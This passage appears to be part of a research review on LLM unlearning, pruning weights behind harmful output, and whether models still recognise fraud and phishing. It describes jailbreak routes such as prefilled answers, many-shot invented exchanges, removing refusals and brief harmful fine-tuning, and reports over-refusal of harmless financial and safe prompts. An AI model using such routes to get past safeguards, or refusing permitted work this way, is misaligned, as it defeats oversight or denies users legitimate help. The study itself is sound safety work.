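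*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Tokens from the forget set act as the trigger, so a harmless question that happens to contain one can produce a wrong or incoherent answer. A model that has unlearned malware might therefore fail on a system administrator's maintenance script as badly as on malware itself.

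RMU may preserve some recognition, because the model can scramble attack text and leave other text alone only if something in its early layers separates the two. When Li, Pan and colleagues applied RMU to Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, activations on the forget set became very large after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless computing text stayed roughly normal. A company running such a model could in principle flag attack-related text by the size of the activations. It could also attach a probe to a layer before the scrambling starts, where the weights are unchanged, though early layers may not yet represent what a script is for.

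Such an alarm would provide only coarse recognition. It might detect that a script resembles hacking material, but not whether the script attacks a network or tests its defenses. It would be even less useful to a security team that needs an explanation, because the later layers have to produce one. This reasoning is based on how RMU works and has not been tested on real scripts.

The fraudulent invoice email poses a different problem because it consists of ordinary business prose. If a developer put such emails in the forget set and used Wikipedia as the retain set, the retain term would do little to protect genuine supplier correspondence, because Wikipedia contains very little of it. Adding genuine invoices to the retain set might not solve this. Li, Pan and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, because similar text could teach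 the model what it was supposed to forget, and genuine and fraudulent invoices use nearly the same words. RMU might then scramble both kinds of email or have little effect on either, and neither result would help the accounts clerk.

### Losses next to the target

Li, Pan and colleagues tested RMU on three models, removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from each. WMDP-Cyber is their exam on knowledge useful for cyberattacks, on which random guessing scores 25%. The other columns come from MMLU, the general knowledge exam that EleutherAI also used. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

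| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | College computer science | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU brought scores on the target exam close to chance, barely changed the overall MMLU score, and mostly preserved scores in college computer science. But scores in computer security, the nearest harmless subject, fell by 20 to 38 points. Yi-34B lost 84% of its margin over guessing on WMDP-Cyber and 64% of its margin on ordinary computer security. Similarly, Yi-34B's score in virology fell from 57% to 22%, while its score in college biology fell only from 89% to 84%.

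The researchers had meant to preserve general security knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. They attribute the loss partly to the Wikipedia retain set, which did not precisely identify the security knowledge RMU should keep. A model with these gaps would probably be worse at explaining a suspicious attachment, whether or not it could still produce one.

WMDP-Cyber also tests some skills that defenders need. About 880 of its 1,987 questions concern reading program code or network packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. These questions are there because attackers read code to find weaknesses, but security analysts do much the same reading to find out what a suspicious program does. A score near chance, which counts as successful unlearning, may therefore mean that the model has also lost part of the analysts' skill.

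In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) examined a sample of 128 of the exam's questions and judged 20 harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. A perfectly selective method would leave the model's knowledge of those answers intact. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, they calculated an ideal score after unlearning of about 30% if the model did as well on the harmless questions as on the rest, and 37% if it answered all the harmless ones correctly. RMU's scores in the table, between 28% and 31%, suggest that it may have removed some harmless knowledge even within the target exam.

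Newer methods aim to be more precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing activations without regard to the features they carry, and proposes disturbing them selectively when subjects overlap. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP-Cyber scores than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. These benchmark results are an improvement, but the overall MMLU score also looked good when Yi-34B lost most of its computer security knowledge.

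### A finer diagnosis

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNCD-Cyber, a test of how unlearning affects separate parts of a model's security knowledge. The forget set, the text to be unlearned, came from threat intelligence reports, which security researchers write largely to help others defend against attacks. GPT-4o rated each report's relevance to offensive operations from 0 to 5. Reports that scored 5 went into the forget set, and those below 2 went into the retain set.

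The exam has about 34,000 questions on attack techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog and 2,000 on harmless computing, such as data structures. Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to two models. The table shows some results for Llama-3-8B, again as percentages of correct answers.

| Unlearning method | Attack techniques | Harmless computing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
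| None | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| NPO with retain training | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.6 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. NPO (negative preference optimization) is a more controlled version that treats the forget text as answers to avoid. Retain training adds ordinary training on the retain set.

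A general exam can be a misleading measure of the damage done by unlearning. Gradient ascent with retain training lowered the model's general knowledge score by only two points but cut its score in harmless computing almost in half. Across the methods and both models, scores on attack techniques and harmless computing were almost perfectly correlated (0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). The methods that removed the most knowledge of attacks also removed the most knowledge of harmless computing.

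Despite that correlation, the two scores didn't always fall equally. NPO with retain training lowered Llama-3-8B's score on attack knowledge by 12 points and its score on harmless computing by only two. Much of the correlation also comes from runs that wrecked the model. Scores below 25% are worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped answering sensibly. RMU hardly removed anything from Llama-3-8B, although its results on the WMDP exam were strong. The experiments used different models, forget sets and settings, so a developer can't assume that RMU will work as well on a new subject as it did in the original experiment.

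For the finer diagnosis, Lang and colleagues borrowed a technique from education that estimates which concepts a student has mastered. They treated each model, at several stages of unlearning, as a student. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(f((θᵢ − βⱼ) ∘ qⱼ)),

where θᵢ lists the model's mastery of each category of attack technique and βⱼ lists how difficult the question is in each. The vector qⱼ contains a 1 for every category that the question tests and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The function f rises with mastery, and σ turns its result into a probability. Fitting this formula to the answers gives a separate mastery score for each category.

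Two of the methods left Llama-3-8B with similar overall scores on attack techniques, 56% and 57%. One mainly weakened the model's knowledge of how attackers prepare accounts and equipment, while the other weakened its knowledge in several categories. NPO with retain training lowered the overall score but left knowledge of reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, largely unaffected. A company choosing a model to explain intrusions would want scores for each category, because an average can hide a gap in the category it deals with most. However, the questions test knowledge of techniques, and a model that answers them well could still fail to notice the same techniques in a long record of network activity.

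### Making a harmful request look ordinary

Easley and Farquhar developed a method called LIRA, which changes how a model represents an instruction before it starts to answer. For unlearning, they train a classifier to detect from the model's activations whether a request calls for offensive security knowledge. They then freeze the classifier and fine-tune the model to minimize the average of

c(g(m))

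over such requests, where g(m) is the activations that request m produces about two-thirds of the way through the model and c is the classifier's estimate that the request is harmful. A second term penalizes changes in the model's answers to harmless requests. The classifier then trains again on the altered activations, and the cycle repeats until the harmful requests look much like harmless ones.

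In Gemma 2 9B, LIRA lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 58% to 37%, and RMU lowered it to about 34%. On free-form answers that the models were supposed to forget, LIRA raised the loss by 5.4 and RMU by 1.7. Neither method noticeably raised the loss on questions about harmless computing. RMU often made the model produce strings of nonsense, while LIRA left its output more fluent.

The result for harmless computing is compatible with the large losses in the first table because the two tests covered different subjects. Easley and Farquhar drew their harmless questions from a WMDP collection about databases, operating systems, web development and similar subjects. RMU had also preserved knowledge of college computer science in the earlier experiment. General computer security is closer to the knowledge being removed, and a model that can still explain a database may have lost the knowledge of how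 password theft works. Easley and Farquhar rightly argue that unlearning tests should focus on the harmless knowledge most at risk. By that standard, their harmless questions should also have included computer security.

LIRA's training objective is a bigger concern for recognition than its exam scores. RMU makes attack text stand out inside the model, whereas LIRA trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests in the same way. Easley and Farquhar found that activations for the two kinds of request became almost indistinguishable along the direction that had originally separated them. A probe along that direction would find little difference between them, and refusal training might have little difference to use. If a bank used this method to remove fraud knowledge, the model might treat a request for a scam message as ordinary office work.

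The same technique can strengthen recognition when it has a different target. To block jailbreaks, Easley and Farquhar trained the model to represent a disguised harmful request the way it represents the plain version, which it already refused. Combined with training against attacks generated inside the model, this cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 57% to 1.5%, and the model refused none of the harmless test requests. The model learned to treat more requests as harmful, whereas in the unlearning experiment it had learned to treat harmful requests as normal.

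### Suppression and forgetting

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of removal. A model may merely stop expressing the knowledge, represent it more weakly internally, or become equivalent to a model that never trained on the data to be forgotten. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires the third, true forgetting, and conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. By "cyber defense" they mean protecting a model from people trying to extract knowledge from it, so their standard concerns security, not the model's usefulness to defenders.

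Tests that look only at a model's answers or activations can make removal seem more thorough than it is. After RMU, Li, Pan and colleagues trained probes to pick the correct answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak that quickly broke the original Yi-34B produced gibberish from the unlearned version. But when they applied RMU to another model and then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues found that modest further training often reverses unlearning even when the new text doesn't contain the missing answers, presumably because much of the knowledge remained in the weights.

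Shallow removal is a weakness when a criminal can retrain the model, but it may leave recognition intact. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 that suppressed a single internal feature specific to French. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it. If fraud worked the same way, a developer could stop a model from writing scam messages without losing its ability to read them. French is only a rough stand-in for fraud, because a warning that explains a scam may need many of the same sentences as the scam itself. Still, the French experiment mainly affected the model's writing, whereas RMU interferes with its reading of a subject. Pruning the weights responsible for harmful output is meant to achieve a similar separation between writing and reading.

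### Confining a subject to removable weights

A developer can make deletion easier by planning for it before pretraining. For each piece of training text, the learning algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, controls which weights a given text can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* develops a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small share of the weights for the unwanted subject.

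Igor Shilov and colleagues tested confinement on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each of the model's blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Three groups of articles then affected the weights differently.

| Training text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labeled as biology | Change | Stay fixed |
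| A tenth of the other articles | Switched off | Change |
| The remaining articles | Change | Change |

The model can use the whole network to make predictions on biology articles, but training on those articles updates only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

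The third group exists because an article on another subject may still contain some biology. What the model learns from such passages also tends to go into the reserved weights, because those weights have already specialized in biology. The team measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens), the model's Spanish after the reserved weights were deleted was only as good as ordinary training on about one million tokens would have made it. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

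On Wikipedia, the researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After deletion, their model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On the three neighboring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by as much as wasting about 6% of the training compute would have.

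To test how durable the removal was, the team retrained each model on biology text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the data. This took 92 million tokens after gradient masking, 92 million after strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after RMU. By this measure, deleting the reserved weights was about as durable as strict filtering. The 92 million tokens equal about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training data, which was 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million.

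These results come from small models, and the team measured only how well the models predicted text. They didn't test whether the models could answer biology questions, recognize a dangerous request or tell one kind of biology from another. Biology also made up a larger share of the training data than dangerous material normally would. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

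Gradient masking should affect recognition more as filtering does than as RMU does, because it leaves the model without knowledge of a subject, while RMU trains the model to scramble it. The filtering experiments in medicine suggest that such a model could still identify the subject but would have more trouble with distinctions within it. Gradient masking was designed to remove everything the reserved weights learned, including whatever would have helped the model recognize the subject.

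Gradient masking's tolerance for missing labels could be a disadvantage with crime. If a filter correctly keeps a police warning about invoice fraud in the training data, the model learns from the warning and retains what it learned. Under gradient masking, an unlabeled warning may resemble the fraud manuals so closely that much of its content goes into the reserved weights, which the developer then deletes. The somewhat weaker results in medicine and chemistry are consistent with this, although the model may instead have lost biology that those subjects depend on.

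A developer could protect the warnings by labeling them as text to keep. The model would then process them with the reserved weights switched off, so it would have to store their content in its other weights. This gives the developer more control than RMU with a Wikipedia retain set, but only if a classifier can reliably separate warnings from manuals. As with filtering, this would work better for malware than for invoice fraud, because even a warning about invoice fraud explains how to commit it. The developer could keep a copy of the model from before the deletion as the fuller version for trusted users.

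## Whether producing harm and recognizing it use the same parts of a model

The experiment on French suggested that a developer might remove a model's ability to write something without removing its ability to understand it. This can work for crime only if producing harm depends on some weights that recognizing it doesn't.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about people. Gilbert Ryle held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is true. One of his arguments is a regress. If acting intelligently always required considering some truth first, nobody could ever begin, because considering a truth can itself be done well or badly and so would require considering a further truth. Ryle had also observed that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. The Stanford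 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of someone who watches a swimmer and learns from an instructor that this is a way to swim. That person now knows a truth about how to swim but might still be unable to do it.

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, people know how to swim if there is a way of swimming that they know they could use. They answer the regress by pointing out that only intentional actions require know-how, and that a person can consider a truth without intending to, as a driver does when braking at a red light. In the swimming example, they say, the observer knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in a practical way. Critics suspect that this "practical" grasp is just Ryle's know-how renamed, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take the proposal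 seriously.

Both views allow for a model that can explain an invoice fraud but can't commit it. Ryle would say that the model doesn't know how to commit the fraud, because explaining it and committing it are separate abilities. Stanley and Williamson could say that the model knows how but lacks the ability, like their example of a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt but can't perform it. Their view gives more reason to worry about methods that remove knowledge, because knowing how to commit the fraud would consist of knowing the same facts that a good explanation relies on. Neither view predicts which weights a model uses for which task.

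Producing harm and recognizing it are also more alike for a language model than for a person. People explain a fraud in words and commit it partly by other means, whereas a model does both by writing text.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this question experimentally in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They worked mainly with three chatbots, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. They pruned the models, which means they set selected weights to zero. They compare this method to the study of brain injuries, where researchers infer what a region does from the abilities patients lose.

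The team first disabled refusals in a copy of each model and had it answer 412 harmful requests. For each answer they computed the loss, L = −log p(answer | request), and for each weight W they computed a signed importance score, averaged over all the answers:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W.

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as W increases. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I(W). If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The harmful answer becomes less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it. With a gradient of +0.2, removing the same weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The team therefore pruned only weights with strongly negative scores. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the gradient stays the same as W shrinks to zero.

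Many weights that help a model write harmful answers also help it write ordinary ones. To protect these, the team scored every weight on 412 everyday instructions and their answers, this time ignoring the sign, since a strong influence in either direction could matter. They then took

pruned weights = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for everyday answers).

For Llama, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. Across the models, the subtraction left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to prune. For Llama, with 8 billion parameters, that would be 40,000 to 80,000. If Llama falls within that range, at least three-quarters of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers were also important for everyday ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers. Harmful answers also require the general language ability in the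 rest of the network.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Pruning an equal number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, and pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmful output less than pruning the top-ranked ones.

### What the pruned models could still do

The team tested production by asking the model for something harmful, refusal by counting how often it declined, explanation by asking why a request was harmful, and detection by asking for a yes-or-no verdict. An automated classifier scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. Pruned models often refused all four kinds of question, so the team also wrote the first few words of the answer and let the model continue. An asterisk in the table marks these results.

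| Test | Llama 8B: before | Llama 8B: pruned | Qwen 14B: before | Qwen 14B: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1)* | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5)* | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Harmful requests called harmful* | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
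| Harmless requests called harmful* | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Requests for a verdict refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Production almost disappeared, while explanation and detection declined much less. This is the best evidence so far that a model can lose its ability to produce harm and keep much of its ability to recognize it. The separation was weaker under a harder attack, in which the team removed the models' refusals, started the answers for them and used requests from a different collection. After pruning, Llama scored 0.35, down from 0.67, and the larger Qwen model scored 0.46.

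Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models still understand harm but that refusal blocks access to this understanding. A company running the model on its own servers can get around the refusal by writing the start of each answer itself. A customer using a chat window usually can't do this, so pruned Qwen would decline almost every time they asked it to explain what is wrong with a harmful request.

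Llama's false alarms are a more serious problem for detection. Suppose a company used the model to screen 10,000 messages, 100 of them scams, and the rates in the table held. The original model would catch 99 scams and flag 198 harmless messages, while the pruned model would catch all 100 scams and flag 3,168 harmless messages. Ordinary messages would presumably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless requests in the test were written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

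The tests also required little knowledge of crime. One request was for a script to hack into a government database and steal confidential information. A model can explain why that is harmful without knowing how an intrusion works. The results therefore apply only to coarse recognition of openly harmful requests. They don't show whether a pruned model could tell a scam from a warning about one, or give a security team a useful analysis.

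The team also pruned the weights behind the other abilities. No two of the four sets shared more than about 3% of their combined weights. Some of this separation may come from the method, since the subtraction removes the general-purpose weights that different abilities are most likely to share.

Despite the small overlap, removing refusals damaged recognition. After the more aggressive of two removal methods, Qwen classified only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 99%. Its explanations were still fluent, but they were wrong. The stated problem with a request about stealing personal information for fraud was its unclear wording, and the stated problem with one about building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, was that the project would be expensive and slow. Removing refusals from an open-weight model to use it for security work might therefore make it worse at recognizing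 harm.

Llama's ability to detect harm was hard to isolate. Pruning more of the weights behind it also lowered the model's trivia scores and made its writing less coherent. In Llama at least, recognizing harm seems to rely heavily on general language ability, so it would be hard to remove by accident without obvious damage to other abilities.

### From malware to hate speech

If a model used separate weights to produce each type of harm, a developer would have to find and prune them separately for each crime. To check whether it does, Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama and Qwen using answers from one category of harm and tested the models on another, excluding requests that belonged to both. For example, when they pruned with malware and tested on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

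Pruning weights chosen using only malware answers made the models produce substantially less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights used to generate malware overlapped considerably with those used for physical harm, while the weights used for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those used for trivia.

Malware and hate speech have almost no facts in common, so the shared weights can't consist of knowledge about how to write malware. They more likely support something general, such as continuing an answer that the model has learned to refuse. If so, pruning them would help a developer who can't list every crime in advance. It would help less against the fraudulent invoice email, which a criminal can request without mentioning fraud, because the weights that Orgad and colleagues prune may play no part in answering such a request. Fraud was not among the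 five categories in their main tests.

These "parts" are also not regions of the model. The team found that removing refusal weights in five to seven neighboring layers, out of 32 to 64, worked as well as removing them in every layer. They found no such narrow band for harmful production. In Llama, the smallest set they found that worked was half the layers, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

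### Where the separation breaks down

The separation appears mainly in models with alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer safe answers. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output the team achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. In both columns, the team wrote the beginning of each answer for the model, and in the second they also removed the models' refusals. OLMo 3 is useful here because its developers released versions from each stage of training.

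| Model | Refusals in place | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 57% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chatbot | 95% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, chatbot without explicit safety training | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base model | 47% | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after fine-tuning on good answers | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final chatbot | 99% | 96% |

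Orgad and colleagues couldn't remove much harmful production from the base versions of Llama and OLMo without also losing general ability. After fine-tuning, pruning OLMo mostly made it refuse more, and the effect shrank once the refusals were gone. Pruning damaged production itself only after DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers infer that alignment training concentrates harmful production in a small, removable set of weights. They acknowledge that a controlled experiment is needed to separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training.

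The base versions of Qwen are an apparent exception, since pruning worked well on them too. But they already refused or cautioned against 40% to 48% of harmful requests, so their pretraining data may have contained examples of refusals. Results also varied with model size. Pruning could not separate the production of harmful content from general ability in a Qwen chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

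The team's method did not separate factual knowledge in the same way. As a control, they pruned the weights behind correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions, and harmful production fell roughly in step with trivia accuracy. Pruning may therefore stop a model from writing a scam, but doesn't look like a way to delete facts about scams. The control covered facts of every kind, so a narrow technical subject might still be easier to isolate.

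Because the knowledge remains, further training can restore a pruned model's ability to produce harmful answers, and training on 30 harmful examples largely did so. Some of the retrained models' answers had the form of a harmful answer but not the substance. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the retrained version of pruned Llama described it in one sentence, while the unpruned model gave a full specification. Even so, 30 examples is far less training than the hundreds of millions of tokens that EleutherAI's filtered models withstood. For an open-weight model, pruning alone would offer little protection against a determined criminal.

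Some attacks worked without retraining. One fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant grants harmful requests. With 16 such exchanges, the pruned Llama model's answers were about as harmful as the original model's (0.25 against 0.22). The attack was much less effective on the Qwen models.

Pruning also made the models refuse or apologize more often when asked harmless questions close to the subjects they had learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues tested this with financial advice, because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, but should answer most others. Llama's refusals of harmless financial questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them but began 73% and 46% of their replies with an apology. This side effect is awkward for recognizing crime, because a customer who asks whether a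 message from a bank is genuine is asking about a subject close to those the model refuses.

### Models that recognize harm and comply anyway

Orgad and colleagues removed the ability to produce harm and found that much of the ability to recognize it remained. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite intervention in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They trained three models to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning them on 300 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test.

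The team fitted probes to the models' activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about security. In the later layers, the probes reached an AUC above 0.97, about the same as before the harmful training.

AUC, which the toxicity experiments use, measures only whether harmful items score higher than harmless ones. Suppose a detector gives two harmful requests scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.1 and 0.2. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but a system that refuses only requests scoring above 0.5 would grant all four. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

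The link between recognition and refusal had evidently weakened in these models. Across the five models that received the harmful training, the probability of opening an answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless requests also turned by an average of 54 degrees (at 90 degrees, it would be unrelated to the original). Tian and colleagues fitted new probes after the training, so these could follow the change. The parts of the model that once turned the signal into a refusal may not have been able to follow it, though the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the drop in refusals.

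A model may also begin to refuse a request and then comply. Tian and colleagues trained a model on harmful cybersecurity examples and looked at 32 requests where its probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9. In 22 cases, the answer began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. A model writes one token at a time, so a correct judgment at the start doesn't determine the rest of the answer.

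The harmful training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the five models' average refusal rate rose from about 4% to 59%. It isn't clear why training a model to comply would have this effect. But models whose activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly refused many of the harmless ones and granted nearly all the harmful ones.

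The reverse can happen too. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights Qwen uses to detect harm, the model no longer classified any of the harmful requests as harmful, but it still refused 81% of them.

### What the probes may have detected

A high AUC may also overstate how much a model understands. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with more than 98% accuracy on test requests from the collections used for training, but often failed on other collections. A probe fitted to Llama 3.1 8B identified only 29% of the harmful requests in one new collection and 42% in another. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the collections used for training.

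The team then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When the team reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of a harmful request. They also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

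Tian and colleagues trained and tested each probe on requests from a single collection, so their AUC could also partly reflect phrasing. However, a probe learns whatever cue best separates its training examples, so it may rely on phrasing even when the model represents the harm itself. The failures that Wang and colleagues found are therefore a reason to distrust the probes, but they don't prove that the models don't represent harm.

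A better test for crime would train probes on pairs of texts with nearly the same wording but different purposes, such as a scam message and a bank's warning that quotes it. It would then test the probes on types of fraud missing from the training examples. High accuracy on those types would be evidence of fine-grained recognition, which neither team measured.

### Losing an ability and never having learned it

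All the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned had learned about harm before they lost the ability to produce it. They resemble a pianist who loses both arms in an accident, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the debate about know-how. She can no longer play, but she may still know how to, and she could presumably still hear a wrong note. That doesn't mean someone with no experience of music would hear it, and likewise the pruned models don't show that a model that had never learned about harm could recognize it.

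Filtering training data and pruning a trained model may both reduce the harmful content a model produces, but filtering removes the knowledge before the model can use it to learn to recognize harm. The pruning results therefore don't show that a model trained on filtered data would recognize harm.

The method finds the relevant weights by scoring harmful answers that the model itself has written, so it could not be applied in the same way to a model that knew nothing about a crime. The separation between producing harm and general ability may also depend on alignment training, which exposes a knowledgeable model to harmful requests and teaches it to refuse them. A filtered model given the same training might learn to refuse without developing the same separation. The probes on models filtered for medical content suggest that the filtered model would still identify the general subject but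 would have more trouble with distinctions within that subject.

No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches on crime. A developer could train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, give both the same post-training, and prune the second until the two were equally poor at writing scams and malware. If the pruned model were clearly better at telling scams from warnings about scams, and the two had about equal general ability, that would be direct evidence that learning about crime first helps recognition. If the two did equally well, the filtered model's general knowledge, perhaps with the post-training examples, would be enough for that task.

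## What detecting fraud and phishing depends on

Without an experiment comparing methods of removing crime knowledge, a developer can estimate the damage to scam detection only by working out what knowledge detection requires. A phishing message contains several kinds of warning sign, and a model can learn to recognize many of them from text that no crime filter would remove.

### The signals in one email

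Suppose the fraudulent invoice email comes from an address at harlow-papers.example, while the real supplier writes from harlowpaper.example. It reads:

> Our bank is closing our old account. Please pay invoice 2207 into our new one by noon today, or we will have to stop your deliveries. You can confirm the change at harlow-billing.example.

The table separates five signals in such a message and the kinds of text that teach a model about each.

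| Signal | Ordinary text teaches | Warnings and victim reports add | Attack samples add | Likely loss from a crime filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and link details | How web and email addresses work | That criminals register near-copies of real addresses | Typical near-copies | Small |
| Pressure | What deadlines and threats sound like | That sudden urgency suggests fraud | The usual phrasing | Moderate |
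| Unusual payment route | How companies normally pay | That criminals ask for new accounts or gift cards | Current excuses for the change | Large if warnings go too |
| False identity | How the real organization writes | Which organizations criminals imitate | What the imitations look like | Moderate |
| Mismatch with business practice | How suppliers normally announce a change | Little | Little | Small |

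These entries are judgments, since nobody has measured them. Ordinary text lets a model notice that something is odd, and warnings teach it that the oddity suggests fraud. A filter that deleted only fraud manuals would therefore preserve most of what the table lists. More would be lost if a less precise filter also deleted police warnings and collections of scam messages.

The information that the warnings add is short enough to fit in a prompt. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 2,742 texts as scam, clean or uncertain. One prompt listed 12 common signs of a scam, such as urgency and requests for unusual forms of payment. Adding the list raised the share of clean texts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recognized from 2.6% to 41.9%, while the share of scams it caught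 fell only from 95.8% to 91.8%. The strongest OpenAI model in the test did slightly worse with the list, labeling 62.6% of the texts correctly instead of 64.1%.

Larger models may already have learned these signs in pretraining. If so, a list might restore part of what a filter had removed, but the experiment included no filtered models. The small model may also have learned the signs already, and the list may only have prompted it to use them.

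Some messages contain too little evidence to judge, however much the reader knows about crime. Human annotators marked 29% of the texts as uncertain because they needed more information, such as the sender's address or where a link led.

### A rule about links

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studied how much phishing detection depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. It tested every pairing of 11 models and 10 system prompts on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. A language model wrote the emails, but the phishing ones contained real malicious links.

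One prompt had the models check whether the link in an email led to the same domain (the main part of a web address) as the sender's email address. With this prompt, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate ones. With six more general prompts, it had caught an average of 33% of the phishing emails. A model with no crime knowledge could do this check, because it only requires comparing two domains.

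The rule suited the test unusually well because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. Real companies often link to other firms' sites, for example to share a document or set up a video call. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them.

Criminals can also satisfy the rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. On 73 such emails, GPT-4o-mini's recall was 30%. Across all 11 models, average recall on these emails was 43% with the link rule and 81% with a minimal prompt that didn't mention links. The rule evidently kept the models from using other signs of phishing. In one case, xAI's Grok described a link's path as unusual but classified the email as legitimate because the domains matched.

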